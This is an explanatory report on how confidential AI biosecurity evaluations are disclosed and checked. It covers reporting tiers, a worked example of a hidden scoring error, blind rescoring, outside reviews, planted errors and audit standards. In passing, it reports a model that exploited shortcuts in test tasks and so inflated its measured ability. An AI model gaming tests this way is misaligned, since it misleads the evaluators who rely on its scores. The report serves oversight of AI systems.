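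The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Tier | Who should see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, a redacted example question, human baselines, main findings, limitations |
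| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, important suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, ways of enhancing the model |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

Developers can move an item to a more restricted tier if the result is alarming. The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because the details of a test the model failed should help an attacker less, and the public is relying on the developer to be right. The case for openness would apply to Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

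The tiers also suit the companies that wrote them. The forum accepts both danger and commercial ownership as reasons for keeping data private. It puts detailed interpretation of results in the trusted tier, though that is where an overconfident judgement is most likely to show. A developer that chooses its own trusted network can leave out its sharpest critics, just as an agency can keep critics out of a compartment.

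The forum suggests that detailed methods for uplift studies should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. But it helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, who published their methods in detail after an advisory board weighed the risks. The trial used stand-in tasks, which made publication easier than it would be for a study of weapons planning.

RAND wrote its framework for its own biosecurity research, so AI developers would have to adapt it. Researchers answer questions about possible hazards before, during and at the end of a project. They rate probability and impact on five-point scales, and a 25-square grid converts the two ratings into a risk category. An independent review body can then advise releasing the work, removing sensitive details or, in rare cases, stopping the project.

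The ratings are still matters of opinion, and RAND's paper has not been peer reviewed. Its approach is useful to AI developers because someone other than the author helps decide what to withhold, both before and after the results are known.

### Hazardous, commercial and embarrassing details

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show hazardous details to an independent body, which can publish a statement about what it saw. The developer still has to decide which details would help an attacker and which would help only a competitor or a critic. The sorting below draws on STREAM and the forum's tiers, but neither document presents it this way.

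| Detail | Main reason to withhold it | What a developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Full threat model | Hazardous | The general type of attacker and task |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Hazardous until fixed | The existence of the flaw, then more once engineers have fixed it |
| Test questions | Some are hazardous, and all lose value if they leak | The number of questions and one redacted example |
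| Scoring guide | May list hazardous steps | The range of scores, the pass mark and how often graders agreed |
| Transcripts | May contain hazardous answers | The number of sessions and the kinds of mistakes the model made |
| Methods for drawing out abilities | Partly hazardous, often commercial | Hours of work, computing budget and the general approach |
| Human baseline and number of participants | No obvious hazard | The figures |
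| Disagreement among experts | Potentially embarrassing | How many disagreed, and about what |
| Time allowed for review before release | Potentially embarrassing | The number of days |

Hong and colleagues showed how to report on transcripts without reprinting the models' answers. They reported that the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for one task, which explains why AI helped less there.

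Methods for drawing out a model's abilities are the hardest to classify. Many experts told the Frontier Model Forum that developers should publish these methods, but others disagreed, and the forum put the methods in the trusted tier. A developer can still say that its testers spent 40 hours on a task, or that doubling the computing budget made no difference. Either fact would help a reader judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

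Developers have even less reason to keep expert disagreement secret. If four of nine specialists thought a model had crossed a threshold, the developer could publish that count without naming the specialists or describing any weapon. STREAM recommends that developers report notable disagreements and state how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

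## Building error correction into confidential AI evaluations

Even an open developer will keep some test questions, transcripts and threat models private, so someone else has to check them in private. Several measures, some already in use, could help. This section follows one flawed study through all of them to show the different mistakes they catch.

### An invented study with a scoring error

An AI company wants to know how much a new model helps novices plan laboratory work. It recruits 80 people and sets them a written exercise on a harmless stand-in task. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Graders mark each answer out of 100, and 60 is a pass. The company will add biological safeguards if the pass rate is at least 20 percentage points higher with the model than without it.

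The software that sends the answers to the graders cuts off everything after 3,000 words. People with the model write longer answers, so they lose more text. Ten people with the model and one without it should have passed but fail because the ends of their answers are missing.

| | Passed with the model | Passed without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 points |
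| Correct | 22 of 40 (55%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 32.5 points |

The company releases the model without the safeguards. Nobody has lied, and a system card that reported the baseline and the number of participants would look sound.

Real tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) tells evaluators to expect wrong answer keys, missing files and unfair scoring. It also describes an opposite error, in which a test overstated a model's ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

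### Sealing the plan in advance

A company can bias a study without touching the data, for example by changing the threshold or the treatment of missing answers once it has seen the results. It can rule this out by fixing its analysis plan beforehand, together with its staff's predictions. If the plan is too sensitive to publish, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment to it:

1. The company writes the plan and adds a long random number to the file.
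2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, like a fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint before the study starts.
4. Afterwards it shows the file to a reviewer, who runs the same formula and checks that the fingerprints match.

Changing one comma in the plan produces a different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal the plan, and the random number prevents anyone from working it out by testing guesses. Without that number, a critic who knew everything except whether the threshold was 10, 20 or 30 points could compute all three fingerprints and see which one matched.

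A dishonest company could seal ten plans and open only the one it liked. A public register with a single entry for each study would prevent this if the company eventually had to open every entry to a reviewer.

In the invented study, sealing the plan would stop the company from raising its threshold to 35 points after someone found the mistake, but would not help anyone find it. Sealing the data would help more. If the company took a fingerprint of each answer on arrival, a reviewer could compare it with a fingerprint of the file the graders received, and the shortened answers would not match. Staff would have to remove names before taking the first fingerprint, or every file would appear to have changed.

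The predictions might also help. If most of the staff had expected a difference of about 30 points, a result of 10 would have been a good reason to look at the raw answers.

### Blind rescoring

In blind rescoring, a second team of graders marks the answers without knowing which group each answer came from or what mark the first team gave it. This catches careless marking and bias towards one group. It can catch the cut-off answers only if the new graders receive the full files. If they get the shortened files, they will fail the same 11 people, and the agreement between the two teams will make the result look more reliable than it is.

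If they work from the original submissions, a small sample is enough. A random sample of ten answers has a 79% chance of including at least one of the 11, and a sample of twenty has a 97% chance. But the sample must be random. If the company rechecks only the passes, because those are the alarming results, it will find none of the 11.

### A second evaluator with its own tests

A second evaluator could repeat the whole study with new participants and its own software. If the true difference is 32.5 points, another study of the same size would find a difference of at least 20 points about nine times in ten. Conflicting results would give both teams a reason to look for an error, though they would not show what it was. Repeating the study would also take months, and few companies would delay a release that long.

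Outside evaluators therefore mostly run benchmarks and short agent tasks. SecureBio, the non-profit that made the Virology Capabilities Test, has tested several OpenAI models before release. For GPT-5.5, it had access to two early versions, called checkpoints, from 2 to 9 April 2026 (SecureBio, 2026). OpenAI switched off its filter for biological content during the test. The later checkpoint outscored nearly all the human experts on SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

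The report discloses what SecureBio could not establish. The later checkpoint refused so many protein-design tasks that the remaining results were hard to interpret. It sometimes gave a partly correct answer after refusing, so the score also depended on how the evaluators counted refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

SecureBio reduced the refusal problem in its next test, described in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by also testing a "railfree" version of the model, which had not learned to refuse dangerous requests. On a task about screening DNA orders, the version OpenAI planned to release refused outright, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. An evaluator with access only to the release version would have learned about the model's safeguards but not its underlying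 ability.

After the limited release in June, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%.

The two reports also show why evaluators need to track versions. In April, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on a test of rare biological knowledge. In the second report, SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68% on the same test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%. OpenAI may have improved the model after April, or the test conditions may have changed. Either way, a checkpoint's result may not apply to the product people use.

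These tests would not have exposed the error in the invented study, because they compare a model with experts rather than measure how much it helps novices. But very high scores would have made the small reported uplift look surprising. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described SecureBio's results as the only independent ones available for the model, apart from an inconclusive METR evaluation of its ability to act autonomously.

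### Outsiders who read the private evidence

A reviewer with full access can read the company's raw data, question its staff and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, all without running new tests. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in 2026 it found a small error much like the one in the invented study.

Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

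In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticised this wording but accepted that all five had changed their answers. METR had read an unredacted version of the report and asked more than two dozen questions. For its next review, METR also received the survey questions and details of the follow-up conversations, and Anthropic revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

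An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Even that is weak reassurance, because "below 50%" was the lowest option on the form. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 1%.

Contacting only the five had the same weakness as rechecking only the passes in the invented study, because it could correct alarming answers but not complacent ones. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the absence of credible reports of the model automating research after months of public use.

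The March review shows that reading a complete report is different from reading the data behind it. In the invented study, a reviewer with only a spreadsheet of marks would find nothing wrong, but if she opened the graders' files and sorted them by length, she would notice several that stopped mid-sentence at exactly 3,000 words.

METR's reviews do not check biological risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that METR lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons and did not review the report's two sections on them. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to commission independent assessments of chemical and biological risks.

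### Outside judges of redactions

METR reads the full text of Anthropic's risk reports and tells the public whether the redactions are justified, which is roughly what McCaslin and colleagues suggest for hazardous details. It considers how much the company has redacted, whether the stated reasons are right, whether the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden material affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought all five redactions were reasonable overall, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance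 that October.

The judge also needs to know relevant facts that the company left out of the report. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than the published score. METR wrote that this made it slightly less worried about the ability being tested, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in other experiments. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published each fact it shared privately.

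In the hypothetical study, the company might redact the 3,000-word limit as a detail of its software. Someone reviewing the redactions could insist on publishing the limit, since it would be of no use to an attacker. A reader might then ask how many answers had reached it.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

When reviewers find nothing wrong, either the work is sound or they have missed something. To estimate which is more likely, the organiser can put known mistakes into the reviewers' copies of the files and count how many they find. Software engineers call this error seeding.

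Suppose the organiser plants ten errors, and the reviewers find six of them along with three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 60% of the real errors. That means the study contained about five real errors (3 ÷ 0.6), and two are probably still there.

This estimate is rough. Finding six of ten planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In the invented study, planting a few wrong totals would not show whether the reviewers would notice shortened answers. The organiser should seal a list of the planted errors before the review, to prove later which ones were deliberate and to make sure none stays in the final report.

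### Correction logs and delayed release

Once somebody finds the 11 shortened answers, the company has to correct every document and decision that relied on the result. These might include the model's system card, the decision to omit safeguards, and the card for a smaller model that the company judged safe by comparison. A correction log that worked like an intelligence agency's source register would show which documents to recall and whom to notify.

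Parts of this system already exist. SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion. METR published two versions of its May review. One assesses Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other allows for the corrections METR expected, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic had answered.

A conclusion can also become wrong even if the original test was sound. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an auditor's findings should lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A recent case shows why this is useful. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even an accurate laboratory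 test of the filters could have led to a wrong conclusion about those chats. To find such a gap, an auditor has to check the company's operations as well as its models.

A company could also agree to release the data after a fixed delay, such as a year, except for passages that an outside body decided to keep secret for longer. Outside statisticians could then find errors that every appointed reviewer had missed. By then the company might have replaced the model, so the correction would mostly help the next study. Some material should never have an automatic release date, because a dangerous laboratory method does not become safer after a year. In the invented study, the company could safely release the word counts and marks while keeping the answers secret.

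### Keeping both the model and the questions private

A developer does not want an evaluator to copy its model, and an evaluator does not want the developer to learn the test questions and train on them. With secure computing, neither has to trust the other with its secrets. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted, to a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip produces a signed statement of which program is running. Both sides check that it is the program they agreed on, then supply their decryption keys. Only the agreed output, such as a total score, leaves the protected area.

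Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The output can also reveal too much. If an evaluator reports the exact score on 100 questions and then on 99 of them, the developer can work out how its model did on the question left out.

SecureBio relies mainly on simpler protections. It keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with no one, and checks whether models do worse on those than on its other questions. It reports only overall scores and forbids developers from training on its tests. OpenAI says it has agreed not to keep evaluators' data when they needed that protection.

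Secure computing would not catch the error in the invented study. If both sides had approved the program that shortened the answers, the chip would confirm that the program had run as agreed. Secrecy might even hide the error, because a reviewer who saw only the total score could not read the answers. A good arrangement would let a few reviewers inspect a random sample of them.

The measures also differ in what they cost and reveal.

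| Measure | Main cost | Who learns more |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed plan | A few hours and a public register | Reviewers, once the company opens the plan |
| Blind rescoring | A second set of graders | The graders, who may see hazardous answers |
| Second evaluator | A week to several months of work | The evaluator, who may use an unreleased model without safeguards |
| Full-access review | Weeks of expert time on both sides | Reviewers, who see raw data and internal doubts |
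| Outside judge of redactions | A few days, for someone who already has access | The judge, who sees all the withheld passages |
| Planted errors | Time spent finding false problems | The organiser, who learns how good the reviewers are |
| Correction log | Staff to maintain it | Readers, who learn how often the company was wrong |
| Delayed release | A security check before publication | Everyone, including attackers and competitors |
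| Secure computing | Special hardware and engineering | Almost nobody, if the hardware works |

An organiser with little money should probably start with the sealed plan, random rescoring from the original files and a correction log. These reveal very little, and rescoring would probably have caught the mistake in the invented study before the company released the model.

### Time, payment and permission to publish

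SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints by hand. That is long enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result or design a new test. Giving the model more computing during a test can also change its score. OpenAI's playbook cites an evaluation of hacking abilities by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the limit.

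METR took longer and reviewed less, covering one section of Anthropic's February report. It began on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April. By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, so the review could correct the record but not influence the release. One compromise would be a short test before release and a longer review afterwards, with an agreed list of findings that would require the developer to restrict the model.

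Evaluators also need money, and AI companies are one source. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some decline, and payment never depends on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses whether they did. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organization accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access and computing credits.

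Even when payment does not depend on the result, it can influence an evaluator who hopes to be hired again. A Tech Policy Press article proposes that companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum contributing the first money. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. Because the forum is an industry body, someone else would have to choose the evaluators.

A developer can control evaluations more directly by requiring permission to publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. They also treat results from an unreleased version of a model as confidential. If OpenAI releases a later version instead, results from the tested checkpoint can remain confidential after the product is on sale. The contract's terms are confidential too, and the public knows some of them because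 OpenAI chose to publish excerpts.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has allowed several critical findings to appear. But a developer with the right to check accuracy can use it to dispute conclusions. Under SecureBio's stricter principles, developers may identify confidential business information in a draft but may not remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. If the principles and the contract conflict, a reader cannot tell from either which would prevail.

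Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR described this right as part of a pilot and hopes to remove it. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which made a quiet veto harder because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared.

METR obtained better terms for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents might act against their own developers. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts, the companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Biological risk evaluators could include the same statement without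 revealing anything hazardous.

### Common standards and government institutes

Developers and evaluators have negotiated most of these terms one contract at a time. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to set a common minimum with its AEF-1 standard. According to SecureBio, the standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. An evaluator can cite the standard when refusing poor terms, but the developer can then look for a less demanding evaluator.

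The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Government evaluators do not need a developer's money, and staff with security clearances can use intelligence about real attackers. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two institutes' work on model capabilities and biological safeguards with "concrete improvements" in its systems. That is the company's own account, and outsiders benefit most from such tests when the institutes publish their own findings.

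Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a ten-member group that issued best practices for third-party evaluators in July. According to a summary by UK AISI, Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive weapons-related data. For the invented study, evaluators would publish the length limit and scoring method but keep the exercise and answers private.

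Government institutes have their own conflicts of interest. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome an alarming result, and officials can classify it. An institute that reports to ministers therefore needs an outside check as much as a company does.

### Audit duties and pledges in 2026

Illinois legislators included an outside audit requirement in SB 315, a bill on advanced AI. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a contract, but if the law is loosely worded, an auditor could satisfy it by confirming only that the company followed its own procedures. In the invented study, the company followed its procedures and still got the wrong result. An audit would be more likely to catch such an error if the law gave auditors access to raw data and stopped companies from replacing an auditor who reported bad news.

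The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Under the code, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but it is unclear what that means in practice. One developer might give evaluators two months with a version of its model that has no safeguards, while another might give them a week with the public product.

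In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company could examine raw files before a release and would not be limited to an eight-day visit. But she might also come to share the company's assumptions, or avoid criticising people she works with every day. Regular rotation, a separate employer and the right to publish would reduce that risk.

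On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it depends on whether each company is willing to appoint a critical auditor and act on the findings.

A company can also leave a review mechanism unused. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

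### More readers, shared methods and empty reviews

Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking hazardous material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten readers and about 22% with 50. This is a strong argument against sending complete transcripts to a large committee, but a weak one against most of the checks in the invented study, because reviewers could find the error from word counts and a few harmless answers. A company could show hazardous details to two or three people and let many more examine the statistics.

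A harder problem is that evaluators may not be very independent of developers or of one another. Developers use the Virology Capabilities Test in their own evaluations, and SecureBio uses it to check them, so a wrong answer in the key would affect both sets of results. SecureBio has also supplied several developers with training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out, according to its review of its work in 2025. This probably made the models safer, but it means SecureBio may be testing systems it helped shape.

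Some of the people who design audits would also carry them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, whose organisations could gain work if its proposals succeed. That does not make the proposals wrong, and specialists have to write them. But as with cleared panels, a few reviewers from neighbouring fields would help. A clinical-trial statistician who had never worked on AI might be quicker to ask how the graders had received their files.

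Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They recommend limits on companies' freedom to shop for friendly auditors, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body to audit the auditors. They also describe four levels of audit, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

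Agreement between reviewers and developers is hard to interpret. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments partly as a way to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". Assessments designed to confirm claims can easily end up always confirming them. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both of its 2026 reviews but found many faults in the reasoning. Anthropic may have been right both times, or METR may have lacked the evidence to disagree. Planted errors would help distinguish careful reviewers from lenient ones. A company could also publish each recommendation with its response. OpenAI did this for a 2025 review of how it tested its gpt-oss models, listing the changes it had made and explaining why it had rejected other recommendations.
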